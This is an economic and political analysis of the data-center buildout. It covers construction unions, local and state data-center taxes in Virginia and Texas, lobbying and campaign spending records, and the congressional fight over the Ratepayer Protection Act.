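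These rules help unions compete. Union members in construction earned a median of $1,585 a week in 2025, 40 percent more than the $1,132 nonunion workers earned. Part of the gap reflects differences in trades and regions, but a contractor who pays less can usually bid less. If every contractor has to pay the prevailing wage, that advantage mostly disappears.

Such rules would probably do little to slow AI. Suppose construction is 20 percent of a data center's full cost, wages are 40 percent of construction (an invented figure), and the rules raise wages by the whole 40 percent. The cost of the project then rises by

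20% × 40% × 40% = 3.2%.

The actual cost increase would be smaller where union members already do much of the work. A hyperscaler that wants its data center soon would rather pay the increase than wait a year for a moratorium to end.

But labor standards can bring unions into a coalition for stricter rules on other issues, such as water use and electricity bills. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, worked with union leaders to write data-center standards that require developers to submit training plans, pay prevailing wages and create at least 200 construction jobs. The laborers' union, LIUNA (2026), called the standards a national model while saying that moratoriums "are not the answer." It also asked for water conservation and protection for households' electricity bills. In California, a local IBEW union supports a bill that would offer faster permits to data centers that meet environmental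 and labor standards and don't raise other customers' costs.

In Congress, Senator Chris Van Hollen involved the building trades unions in drafting his Power for the People Act, which would encourage data centers to supply their own power and cover the extra costs they cause. NABTU (2026) endorsed it for its worker protections. In Illinois, by contrast, unions opposed a bill that required data centers to supply their own energy. Van Hollen's bill relies on incentives and includes labor standards. It would also apply nationwide, so a developer couldn't avoid it by moving from Illinois to Indiana or from Colorado to Wyoming. New power plants also create work for boilermakers and pipefitters, which gives some unions a reason to support such a rule.

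The trades could be useful allies for people who want conditions on construction, especially national ones, provided that the conditions don't reduce the number of projects much. They would be poor allies for anyone who wants to use conditions to slow the buildout. Labor standards also don't seem to be enough to win their support for a halt. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium bill includes provisions for union labor and prevailing wages (Troutman 2026), and the trades have lobbied against it anyway.

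### Building unions and limits on AI models

No building union appears to have taken a public position on limiting AI models themselves. McManus came closest when he wrote to Pallone that "meaningful guardrails on artificial intelligence and data centers are necessary." He didn't say what the guardrails should be, and he wanted any legislation to protect construction jobs.

Other statements suggest that some union leaders might dislike a training limit. Nettie Stuckey, an IBEW strategist, said the United States should lead in AI, and Levy reports that unions have begun arguing that the country is in a race with China. But they have used these arguments to defend construction, and an electrician has little reason to care what a data center computes as long as companies keep ordering new ones.

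The wider labor movement has said more about AI, mostly about how employers use it. The AFL-CIO's technology institute helped lead a letter to Congress that warned of discrimination and damage to workers' rights. The letter was published in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). Congress could address those problems without limiting model training.

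The moratorium bill would halt data center construction until Congress passes comprehensive legislation on AI's economic, environmental and safety effects, according to the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). If it became law, the building trades would have a strong reason to lobby for AI safety legislation, since their members couldn't go back to work on new data centers without it.

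## Counties and states that depend on data centers or subsidize them

A county and a state can have opposite interests in the same server. In Virginia, the county charges property tax on the server every year, while the state exempts many data centers from sales tax. At the state's minimum sales tax rate of 5.3 percent, the exemption saves the owner of $1 billion of servers at least $53 million. If the servers are in Loudoun County, the owner pays the county about $68 million in property tax over six years. Loudoun comes out well ahead, but counties without data centers lose a little because part of the lost sales tax would have paid for schools and roads all over Virginia.

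### Loudoun County's dependence on data centers

Loudoun, a suburban county near Washington, D.C., claims the highest concentration of data centers in the world. Data centers generated 38 percent of its general fund revenue when the fiscal 2026 budget was proposed, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. For fiscal 2027, which began in July 2026, they account for 45 percent of local taxes, according to the Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget*, slides from a group that wants the county to rely less on data centers. The county's dependence has probably grown by less than the difference between those figures, because the general fund also includes money that doesn't come from local taxes. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) puts the county's data center revenue at $1.3 billion this year.

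Homeowners in Loudoun County have benefited from a property tax cut of about 30 percent over the past decade, Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) reports. The current rate is 80.5 cents per $100 of value, or $4,025 a year on a $500,000 house. Rising home values will still add about $141 to the average bill this year, but the county lowered its vehicle tax to offset the increase, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*.

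### How the server tax falls as chips age

Loudoun taxes data-center equipment on a percentage of what the owner paid for it:

*tax = purchase cost × assessment percentage × tax rate*

The rate is $4.15 per $100, or 4.15 percent. The assessment percentage falls every year, on a schedule that the county revised for 2026 and that DMA, a tax consulting firm, has published. An owner who buys $1 billion of equipment pays:

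| Tax year after purchase | Assessment percentage | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | $24.9 million |
| Second | 45 | $18.7 million |
| Third | 30 | $12.5 million |
| Fourth | 15 | $6.2 million |
| Fifth | 10 | $4.2 million |
| Sixth and later | 5 | $2.1 million a year |

If the owner doesn't replace the equipment, the county's revenue from it falls by 92 percent in five years, even if every chip still works. Other Virginia counties have similar schedules. The economic development agency of Henrico County, near Richmond, lists assessments that start at 50 percent and fall to 10 percent by the fourth year, with a lower tax rate of $2.60 per $100.

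A company that buys $1 billion of equipment every year and scraps it after six years pays Loudoun County $68.5 million a year in tax. If it skips one year's purchases, its tax falls 36 percent, to $43.6 million. After two years without purchases, the tax is $24.9 million. If the company instead halves its purchases, its tax falls 18 percent in the first year and eventually settles at half the old level. The county's revenue would therefore fall more slowly than a chipmaker's, which would drop as soon as purchases did, but faster than a landlord's rent, which doesn't depend on the age of the chips.

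Loudoun has already had a small version of this problem. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reports that the county overestimated its revenue one year because data centers upgraded their equipment more slowly than expected, mainly due to trouble with the power grid. The following year's forecast was too low. The county had also underestimated revenue earlier, in fiscal 2018, when it collected $195.2 million in computer equipment tax, about $40 million more than budgeted, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Data Center Dividend* (2019).

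In 2023 the county created a reserve called the Revenue Stabilization Fund, with a target size of 10 percent of the county's yearly tax revenue from data centers. The fund held $80 million by fiscal 2025, and the proposed 2026 budget included another $47.7 million, which would bring it slightly above the target.

The fund would cover the shortfall from a bad forecast but not from a long pause in chip purchases. By the county's figures, data-center real estate was worth about $41 billion at the start of 2025, and the value of commercial property grew by another 31 percent the next year. At the current tax rate, the data centers' buildings and land would yield about $430 million, so equipment probably accounts for the other $870 million or so of the $1.3 billion. If companies stopped buying equipment for a year and tax revenue from it fell by a third, the county would be short $290 million,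 more than twice what the fund was due to hold.

If the county made up the whole $290 million difference from property tax, the average homeowner's bill would rise by roughly $1,300, from $6,280. Each cent on the tax rate was worth $17.3 million in the 2026 budget, so the rate would have to rise by about 17 cents. The increase would be somewhat smaller today because property values have grown, and the county could also cut spending or draw on the fund.

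Loudoun's revenue therefore depends on continued chip purchases as well as on existing buildings. A construction moratorium that let owners install new chips might cost the county little for several years, and could even raise its revenue if hyperscalers filled old buildings with more expensive machines. But a slump in AI spending would reduce revenue within a year, even if the county approved every proposed building. A training limit would do the same if it led companies to buy fewer chips. Installing new chips in old buildings can't always substitute for construction, though, because new chips often need more power and cooling than an old site can provide. Marketplace reports that the county has had to keep approving data centers to maintain its revenue as older ones depreciate.

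### The cost of Virginia's sales tax exemption

Virginia introduced its data-center tax exemption around 2008, when it was losing projects to North Carolina and other states despite its excellent fiber networks. An operator usually has to invest at least $150 million and create at least 50 well-paid jobs to qualify. Legislators expected the exemption to cost about $2.1 million in fiscal 2009, according to The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026). It saved data centers $928.6 million in fiscal 2023 and about $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025.

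Another common figure, $1.6 billion a year, appears in Diaz and Levy (2026), *Virginia's starting to question whether its giant tax breaks for data centers*. The two estimates most likely differ because the larger one includes sales tax that would have gone to local governments. In Virginia, that local tax is 1 percent of the purchase price. Data centers made $33.2 billion of exempt purchases in fiscal 2025, according to Wingfield (2026), *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*. The local part would therefore be about $330 million, close to the gap between the two estimates. But the $1.6 billion is also a projection, and it may have been too low.

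Virginia would gain less than either figure by ending the exemption, because some companies would put their servers in another state instead. The legislature's research agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), estimated that each dollar of tax given up brought back about 48 cents in other state revenue. If that ratio still holds, the net cost is about half the headline figure. The ratio depends heavily on how many data centers came to Virginia because of the exemption, which nobody can observe directly.

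### Virginia's 2026 budget fight

Early in 2026 the Virginia Senate voted to end the exemption in 2027. Twenty-one Democrats and seven Republicans voted in favor. Senators expected the change to raise more than $1.9 billion over the two-year budget, with nearly $1 billion of that going to the general fund. They planned to spend the money on health care, childcare and public employees' pay. L. Louise Lucas, the Democrat who chairs the finance committee, asked critics which of those the Senate should give up.

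The House of Delegates, which Democrats also control, wanted to keep the exemption through 2035 and require data centers to meet stricter clean-energy standards. Its budget assumed no new revenue from data centers. Governor Abigail Spanberger, another Democrat, was wary of breaking the state's commitments to companies that had already invested. Her concern was reasonable, since companies must sign an agreement with the state to get the exemption.

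The industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, warned that the tax would "effectively halt investment," and the electrical workers' union lobbied legislators to protect data centers. Senator Richard Stuart, one of the Republicans who supported repealing the exemption, thought the tax wouldn't slow construction "one iota." He may have been closer to the truth, at least for companies that need to be near Virginia's networks. A 5 or 6 percent tax on servers is a large sum, but the companies paying it have nearly tripled their capital spending in two years.

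Virginia's legislature adjourned its regular session without a budget. With a state government shutdown approaching on July 1, negotiators agreed to a new tax on data centers' electricity and left their sales tax exemption unchanged. The exemption lasts until 2035, and companies that invest and hire enough can keep it until 2040 or 2050. *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026) describes the electricity tax as the first statewide tax of its kind in the country. The agreement also included a framework for noise standards and rules on cooling systems.

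The electricity tax is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour until June 2028. A data center that uses 100 megawatts around the clock would pay

100,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.011 = $9.6 million a year.

The state can keep at most $600 million a year from all data centers combined and must return the rest to qualifying operators. It would reach the cap at 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 6.2 gigawatts. Beyond that point, new data centers would add nothing to the state's revenue or to the industry's total net payments.

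The settlement favors data centers, which will pay at most $600 million a year and keep an exemption that was worth $1.9 billion in 2025. Ending the exemption would have made every new chip more expensive, whereas the electricity tax applies to all running equipment, including old servers that their owners don't plan to replace. Avoiding a higher price on new equipment suits Loudoun, which collects most of its tax on a server in the first years after purchase.

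Businesses in Loudoun still objected. Tony Howard, president of the county's chamber of commerce, argued in *Virginia Should Not Balance Its Budget on One Industry* that the state had singled out a successful industry and would make other employers nervous too. He cited an industry report that credited data centers with 112,000 jobs and more than $1.5 billion a year in state and local taxes. He accepted that complaints about noise, power and water deserved attention.

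The fight partly supports the coalition claim. A trade group, a union and a local business association all defended data centers, and the exemption survived. But the House and the governor had their own reasons to keep it, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying achieved. The defenders also failed to prevent the new tax, and they may soon have to defend the exemption again because the legislature ordered a study of data-center taxes, with recommendations due by December 15, 2026.

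### Texas turns against its tax break

Texas created its tax exemption for data centers in 2013 and expected it to cost little. The exemption cost between $5 million and $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022 and more than $150 million in 2023, and it will cost at least $1.3 billion in 2026, according to *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026). The state comptroller's office expects the state to lose $3.2 billion over the next two-year budget, up from the roughly $180 million it projected for the same budget three years earlier. The new estimate may also be too low, given how many data centers companies are building.

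The state has also done little to check that companies meet the exemption's terms. Cobler (2026) reports in *Audits lag for Texas data centers getting sales tax break* that by July 2026 the state had audited only 20 of the 138 data centers that qualified, and that six of the 20 were breaking the rules. The violation rate for all 138 may be lower if auditors picked the most likely offenders first.

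Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had championed the industry and called Texas the "epicenter" of AI development. But in a June 2026 letter to the state's electricity regulators, Abbott (2026) asked for the repeal of sales tax exemptions and other "outdated or unnecessary incentives." He also wanted data centers to use water-efficient cooling, report their power and water use, and reduce noise for neighbors. Martinez (2026), in *Greg Abbott recommends data center industry crack down*, adds that Abbott wanted new sites to bring power generation to the grid and pay for their own connections.

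Abbott wasn't trying to stop construction, and his letter said Texas still welcomed investment. E&E News' *Texas governor talks tough on data centers, calls for clampdown* notes that the letter did little to change existing rules. In the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Wayne Christian Backs Abbott's Data Center Measures to Protect Texans, Grid Reliability* (2026), Christian, one of the state's oil and gas regulators, supported the measures as an alternative to "fear-driven bans." The Data Center Coalition welcomed Abbott's proposals in general terms but objected to uniform rules for such a varied industry.

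The cost of the exemption and the number of proposed projects probably explain Abbott's change. The cost matters especially in a state without an income tax. Texas' grid operator later had requests for more than 474 gigawatts of new connections, about 90 percent of them from data centers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*. That total is more than five times the grid's record demand. Most of those projects will never be built, so Texas loses little by discouraging some of them.

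Repeal has a reasonable chance when the legislature meets in January 2027. Senator Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the finance committee, called the cost "unsustainable" in April and filed a repeal bill in November (KRIS 6 News, *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions*, 2026). Lawmakers have ended an incentive of similar size before, a program that let manufacturers avoid local school taxes. But the industry has time to respond. Holland & Knight lawyers Megally, LeDoux and Ohlenforst (2026) advised developers, owners and investors in July to consider engaging in the legislative process.

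### Is the exemption a subsidy?

Critics say the exemptions subsidize companies that don't need the help. The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy group that wants more spending on public services, notes that the exemption accounted for over half of the state's economic development spending in the ten years to 2024. Five companies received 82 percent of the benefit in 2023. The institute argues that the money could have paid for schools and roads, and considers the new electricity tax a small part of what the companies owe.

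Walczak (2026), in *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, replies that states shouldn't tax this equipment in the first place. Most economists think sales taxes should apply to what people consume, not to the machines businesses use to produce it. When a state taxes machines too, the tax can build up at every stage of production. Suppose a cloud company pays 6 percent tax on $1,000 of servers and passes the $60 on to a clothing shop. The shop adds the $60 to the price of its clothes, and its customers pay another $3.60 in sales tax on it. A tax on a supermarket's computing also raises food prices, even in states that exempt food from sales tax to help poor families.

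Walczak finds that 46 states either exempt manufacturing machinery automatically or have no general sales tax. For data-center equipment the number is 38, and only two of those exempt every data center automatically. He attributes the difference to older tax laws, which described machines that made physical goods. When states extended the exemption to servers, they added conditions on investment and jobs. He argues that these conditions made an ordinary feature of the sales tax look like a favor.

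Walczak's argument about tax design is strong, and the critics have no good answer to his comparison with factories, but it is a weaker defense of states' existing exemptions. Virginia's rules generally exclude operators that invest less than $150 million, so a small data center pays a tax that Amazon avoids. Walczak would fix this by exempting everybody, which would cost the state more. His theory also doesn't help a legislator who needs money for teachers this year. Virginia's compromise conflicts with his theory too, because electricity is as much a business input as a server is.

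If taxes on equipment drive investment to other states, repealing the exemption for data center equipment in one state would mostly move data centers elsewhere. If every state repealed its exemption, companies couldn't avoid the tax by moving within the country, but it would add only about 5 to 7 percent to the price of equipment in most places. Repeal is therefore a good way to raise money, but it would do little to slow the buildout.

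Some rules could affect chip purchases more than their purpose suggests. In March 2026, Washington state legislators were considering a bill to keep the tax exemption for new data centers but end it for existing ones that replace or upgrade their equipment. The bill would discourage the kind of purchases that a county like Loudoun relies on.

### Why some hosts began to restrain data centers

States mostly want to charge data centers more. A tax exemption that cost $2 million a year drew little opposition, but one that costs nearly $2 billion competes with teachers' raises for state money. In Wilson's terms, the issue was client politics while the taxpayers who covered the cost didn't notice it. The tax break became controversial because the industry grew so much, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the coalition claim were true.

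Counties that already receive data-center revenue have a different reason to refuse a new project. They keep the revenue from existing sites, and nearby residents don't have to live with another building. In July 2026 the supervisors of Prince William County, Loudoun's neighbor, unanimously rejected a plan change that would have cleared the way for a data-center project of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026).

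Prince William County has meanwhile more than doubled its tax on the computer equipment in its existing data centers. It raised the rate from $2.15 per $100 of value to $3.70 in 2024 and then approved $4.15 (Prince William County 2025). For fiscal 2027 the rate went to $4.50, while the rate for homeowners fell, according to the Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*, a message from one of the supervisors. The county reported that data centers kept investing in equipment after the first increase. An owner can't move a finished building, and probably won't leave it empty to save a few percent a year on its contents. But a company with sites in several places can send its newest chips elsewhere, which limits how far the county can raise the tax.

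Loudoun is moving in the same direction, which Tom's Hardware's *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building* attributes to residents' resistance. Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired teacher on a fixed income, told Marketplace that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax if that would stop the data centers. That is close to the estimated $1,300 that a year without chip purchases might cost the average homeowner. Many of her neighbors would refuse to pay that much, but the county supervisors seem to expect building to end soon. According to the Loudoun Coalition, they unanimously supported a 2027 budget that recognized the "coming end" of the buildout, and the county is using some of its data-center revenue to reduce new borrowing.

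This fits poorly with the comparison to weapons contracts, because Thorpe's reasoning about dependent places implies that Loudoun should be the industry's fiercest defender. An arms factory needs new orders to keep its workers, but a county can collect tax on its existing data centers for years without approving another. Loudoun would have much more reason to fight a rule that closed those sites or kept new chips out of them.

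Places considering their first data center have no data center revenue to protect, and they may have to give up much of the future revenue to win the project. Suppose a data center would pay $10 million a year in property tax and cost the county $2 million a year in roads and services. If two similar counties want it, one may offer to waive $3 million, the other $5 million, and the bidding can continue until the winner keeps barely more than its costs. Loudoun mostly avoided this bidding because companies wanted to be near its fiber networks, but a rural county with cheap land and a power line competes with many similar counties.

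At a meeting of the National Association of Counties in early 2026, one local official complained of a "race to the bottom," according to Route Fifty's *Localities bemoan apparent 'race to the bottom' on data centers*. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution said negotiations over data centers are lopsided because local governments often lack the expertise to judge a deal. Daniel Goetzel of Harvard, who wrote a report with Muro, said the benefits arrive early, which suits elected officials on four-year terms. A server tax like Loudoun's strengthens that incentive, because 64 percent of the first six years' revenue comes in the first two.

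Some of these places will still welcome a data center, especially if they have lost other employers and can negotiate well. But a county that has waived most of the tax to attract one gets little beyond temporary construction jobs, so it has less reason to defend the industry later. Developers who want lasting local support might do better to pay the full tax.

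## What lobbying and campaign records show

*Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* (Cama, 2026) found that more than 200 organizations reported lobbying the federal government on data centers between April and June 2026, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier. The organizations include utilities, technology companies, real estate developers and building unions, which fits the third step of the coalition claim. But the count also includes environmental groups that want to restrain data centers, such as Food & Water Watch and the Sierra Club, so it doesn't measure the size of a coalition.

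Organizations also had more to lobby about, because the main data-center bills of 2026 didn't exist a year earlier. Elizabeth Whitney, who represents electric cooperatives and city-owned utilities, told Cama that almost all her clients were lobbying on data centers.

### What a federal disclosure contains

Companies that employ lobbyists report to Congress every quarter, and so do the lobbying firms they hire. Each report gives one total for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It also lists the lobbyists, the bills and issues they worked on, and the agencies or chambers of Congress they contacted. It doesn't divide the money among the issues, and it seldom shows which side the client took.

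The American Public Power Association (2026), which represents utilities owned by cities and towns, filed an unusually detailed lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026. For many bills, the association stated whether it supported the bill or had concerns. But it gave only a single total of $300,000 for subjects ranging from data centers' effect on electricity prices to wildfires, fish passages at dams and other companies' broadband cables on power poles. The report therefore doesn't show how much it spent on data centers. Other reports are much vaguer. One in the U.S. Senate (2026) database describes its real-estate issue only as "Land development with respect to AI Data Centers and federal regulation."

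It is easy to count the same money twice when adding lobbying reports together, because a company's total normally includes what it paid outside firms, which report those payments again as income. Totals also depend on which reports they include. For the second quarter of 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* gives $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* gives $5.3 million for Alphabet, Google's parent. Issue One probably added reports from other Alphabet companies.

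Federal reports omit advertising and state lobbying, and states have their own disclosure rules. VPAP, a site that publishes Virginia's records, lists the president of the Data Center Coalition as a lobbyist on "all policy issues that impact Virginia's data center industry." That is even less specific than a federal report, which would at least list the bills. Virginia's campaign records are more precise. According to VPAP's *Data Center Coalition*, the trade group's political committee took in $490,100 between June 2024 and March 2025 and spent $186,067.

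### How much each group spends

American utilities were on track to spend $150 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from $132 million in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Utility Lobbying Jumps 14% Amid AI Boom, Clean Energy Turmoil* (2025). That projection, from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, may be slightly high. A Bloomberg story reposted by Communications Today puts spending at almost $108 million in the first three quarters, and at that pace the year's total would be about $144 million.

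The fourth quarter seems to have been busier. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade group for investor-owned utilities, spent $1.95 million in the third quarter and $2.33 million in the fourth, an increase of 19 percent, according to Legis1, a site that summarizes lobbying reports. It spent about $2.56 million in the first quarter of 2026. The total for all utilities in 2025 was therefore probably between $144 million and $150 million.

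A utility's lobbying budget gives little idea of how much it has at stake. Much of the money has little to do with data centers, and the sums are tiny next to what the companies plan to build. PG&E and Southern spent more on lobbying than any other energy companies in the second quarter of 2026, at $3.5 million and $3.2 million. But Legis1 found that PG&E's report centered on grid security and infrastructure bills. At its second-quarter rate, Southern would spend $64 million over five years, less than 0.1 percent of its $85 billion construction plan.

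The Data Center Coalition's lobbying is a better guide to the industry's concern, because its members formed it to deal with data-center policy. Its members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with landlords. It spent $123,000, $125,000 and $360,000 in the first three quarters of 2025, according to OpenSecrets figures in a newsletter kept by the Archive of Political Emails. In the fourth quarter it spent more than $500,000, including $50,000 specifically on data-center lobbying, according to Larreal, Dayak and Lozada in *Utility and AI interests are spending millions lobbying Congress, Trump*. The $50,000 figure probably comes from a separate report by an outside firm, since a client's own report doesn't divide its total by issue.

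The trade group's spending then fell to $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Bisnow's *Data Center Lobbying Muscle Shifts To Statehouses As Local Battles Boil*. In the second quarter it was about $480,000, 284 percent more than a year before. The spending is growing fast but is still modest. Equinix, a single landlord, reported spending $480,000 on its own lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, a third more than the whole trade group spent that quarter.

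Nvidia now spends less on federal lobbying than Anthropic. The table's figures come from The Next Web, Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) and Issue One's *Reeling from major lawsuit losses, Big Tech injects huge sums*.

| Company | July–September 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $1.0 million | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
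| OpenAI | $0.92 million | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Meta spends far more on lobbying than any of them. It reported $5.99 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $5.9 million in the third, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Food & Water Watch, which supports a construction moratorium, reported less than $5,000 for the second quarter.

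Nvidia's lobbying spending peaked while it was fighting the GAIN AI Act, then fell by a third. Senator Banks said Nvidia spent $5 million against the act, but its lobbying reports for the second half of 2025, when Congress was deciding on the measure, total $3.3 million for all issues. Banks may have counted a longer period or other kinds of spending, or he may have attributed all of Nvidia's lobbying spending to the act.

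Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* finds that the number of lobbyists who reported working on data centers rose from 68 in 2022 to more than 400 in 2025. It also counts more than 3,500 lobbyists on AI issues, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, and argues that they have throttled federal regulation of AI. But it treats self-driving cars as an AI issue and includes anyone who listed an AI issue even once during the year. The count shows that many industries now care about AI policy, but not that they want the same thing or that Congress would have regulated AI without their lobbying.

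### Ohio's lobbying records

Organizations hired hundreds of lobbyists to influence Ohio's House Bill 646, according to state records cited in *Ohio data center legislation drew hordes of lobbyists* (Tobias and Zuckerman, 2026). The bill would have halved the state's tax break for data centers and set new environmental and electricity standards for them. In June 2026, legislators tried to pass data-center rules just before their summer recess, but the effort failed over the tax break, according to *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (Donaldson, 2026).

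An earlier, much smaller count by Signal Ohio found at least 51 lobbyists working for the Data Center Coalition and its members, including 19 for Google and 14 for Meta. The developers QTS, CyrusOne and Vantage had hired their own. The larger number presumably includes everyone else with an interest in the bill, and some of them may have supported it. Manufacturers and ordinary utility customers, for instance, could gain if data centers had to pay more for power.

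A careless count of Ohio's lobbying records can also be too high. OLIG's *2025 Ohio Lobbying Statistics Report* (2026), from the state office that registers lobbyists, explains that Ohio records each working relationship as an "engagement." A lobbyist who deals with the legislature, the executive branch and the state's retirement systems for two employers has six engagements, even though only one lobbyist and two employers are involved.

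The records show that data-center companies lobbied heavily and that the bill stalled, but they don't prove that the lobbying stalled it. Legislators disagreed about the tax break, and the lobbying may have widened that disagreement or merely accompanied it. The legislature can still act on the bill, and in *Ohioans shouldn't foot the bill for data centers*, Ohio Citizen Action, which supports the bill, says it expects legislators to take it up again before the session ends.

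### Groups that campaign together

The best evidence that utilities, landlords and technology companies act together is the AI Infrastructure Coalition, which started in November 2025. Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* lists 15 members. Five are utilities or own them (Duke Energy, Entergy, NextEra, PG&E and Pinnacle West), two are landlords (Digital Realty and QTS), and three are hyperscalers (Google, Meta and Microsoft). The others are the oil company ExxonMobil, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the network companies Cisco, Corning and Lumen. Former Senator Kyrsten Sinema and former Representative Garret Graves lead the coalition.

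The group says it represents every layer of the industry, from chipmakers and power suppliers to AI developers. It told Axios that it would promote President Trump's AI Action Plan and push back against greater scrutiny of the industry, which is very close to what the fourth step of the coalition claim predicts. The group also includes utilities and hyperscalers, which were missing from the building unions' American Infrastructure Alliance. QTS belongs to both groups.

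Membership doesn't show how much a company contributes, though. A utility might pay a modest fee because it wants faster permits for power lines and have no interest in the rest of the agenda. The list includes no union, local government, chipmaker or leading AI startup, although the group says chipmakers and AI developers are part of the industry it represents. Much of the group's early work has been local. *When a big-time politician walks into a local zoning battle* (Plautz and Snider, 2025) reports that Sinema has personally taken part in disputes over data-center sites, which has irritated some of the local politicians who have to approve them.

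The Data Center Coalition has its own advertising campaign, America Connects. Heatmap's *Inside the Data Center Lobby's Quiet Ad Blitz* traces at least eight state campaigns, including Texas Connects and Indiana Connects, to one nonprofit that the trade group created. The campaigns' websites had no contact details and were registered through a firm that hides its customers' names. One Texas advertisement, which credits data centers with good jobs and billions in taxes, had more than 12 million views.

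Josh Levi, who runs the Data Center Coalition, told Heatmap that developers, companies in the supply chain and "workforce voices" pay for America Connects. If that is right, suppliers, and perhaps unions, are again campaigning alongside technology companies. But Levi wouldn't say how much they spend, and nobody can work it out from public records, so the Data Center Coalition's $480,000 a quarter in federal lobbying may be a small part of what the industry spends on politics.

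Build American AI had about $50 million in cash when it announced a campaign for data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. That is roughly 100 times what the Data Center Coalition spends on federal lobbying in a quarter. Build American AI is a nonprofit with ties to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports the AI industry. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Build American AI is also starting a super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who agree with it and oppose those who don't.

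Leading the Future's founding donors were mainly AI investors and executives, including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. People who made their money in AI and technology are therefore paying to protect data centers, whereas proponents of the coalition claim usually expect utilities and unions to protect the AI companies. These donors also accept some conditions on construction. For example, Build American AI praised Governor Abbott's demands on data centers in Texas as the right balance.

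Bisnow also reported political spending in Texas, where the Meta-backed group Forge the Future spent $1.3 million on primaries and Elon Musk spent $500,000 on state senate races. Very little had gone to local candidates by mid-2026. Sam Bernhardt of Food & Water Watch suggested that if a large company tried to decide a local election, it would provoke a backlash and help its opponents. If so, the industry may care about town councils even though it spends little on their elections.

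### The Ratepayer Protection Act

In June 2026 the Data Center Coalition supported the Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340), a bill on electricity costs, but within weeks it opposed the bill. Cama judged the act the data-center bill closest to passing Congress. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced it on June 18, according to PolicySoup's *Ratepayer Protection Act*.

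The original bill covered any new customer, other than a household, with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts at one site. It proposed that these customers pay the full cost of the power plants, lines and other equipment a utility adds to serve them. It also proposed that the utility get a financial guarantee before building, so that other customers wouldn't pay if the project failed. State regulators would have to start considering these rules within a year and decide on them within two, but they could reject them.

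Shimel reconstructs what happened next in *Who really pays for America's data-center boom?*, an investigation for the publisher Techstrong. Five days after the bill appeared, a group of large industrial energy users asked for changes and supplied a new definition that would limit the bill to computing. The steel industry's trade group also objected, since a large steel mill could need 100 megawatts too. Two days later the Data Center Coalition endorsed the broad version, and Levi said the industry was committed to paying the full cost of its energy. Google and Microsoft also supported the broad version.

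A week after the manufacturers' letters, a new draft limited the bill to facilities used mainly for data storage and computing. The steelmakers thanked Congress, while the Data Center Coalition switched to opposing the bill, arguing that it now singled out data centers. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the new version 52 to 0.

The switch has reasonable explanations, even though the new draft didn't raise the amount a data center would owe for its own equipment. If a utility spends $100 million to serve a new steel mill and spreads the cost over all its customers in proportion to the power they use, data centers that use 30 percent of the power would pay $30 million of it. The mill would pay nothing toward the data centers' equipment. Data-center companies may also fear that Congress will find it easier to add duties to a law that already names their industry. And they lost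 an ally in the steelmakers, who would have had good reason to keep the broad version mild.

Shimel doubts that the public promise to pay is consistent with the later opposition. The criticism is fair, though an industry can want to pay its own costs and still object when its neighbors don't have to pay theirs.

The manufacturers got what they wanted. The new draft closely followed their letter, which suggests that the letter worked, although committee staff might have reached a similar definition on their own. The data-center industry, whose trade group has the backing of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, failed to win a single vote against a fairly weak bill. Representative Brett Guthrie, the committee's Republican chairman, said that data-center builders had been poor at explaining their value to communities, and that he couldn't see a scenario "where they just do whatever they want." The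 Senate has since passed a permitting bill with its own ratepayer protection provision, according to Heatmap.

Shimel counted 53 reports from the second quarter that mentioned H.R. 9340, filed on behalf of 50 organizations:

| Type of organization | Number |
|---|---|
| Utilities, grid operators and electricity associations | 22 |
| Manufacturers and other industrial companies | 14 |
| Data-center companies and technology trade groups | 8 |
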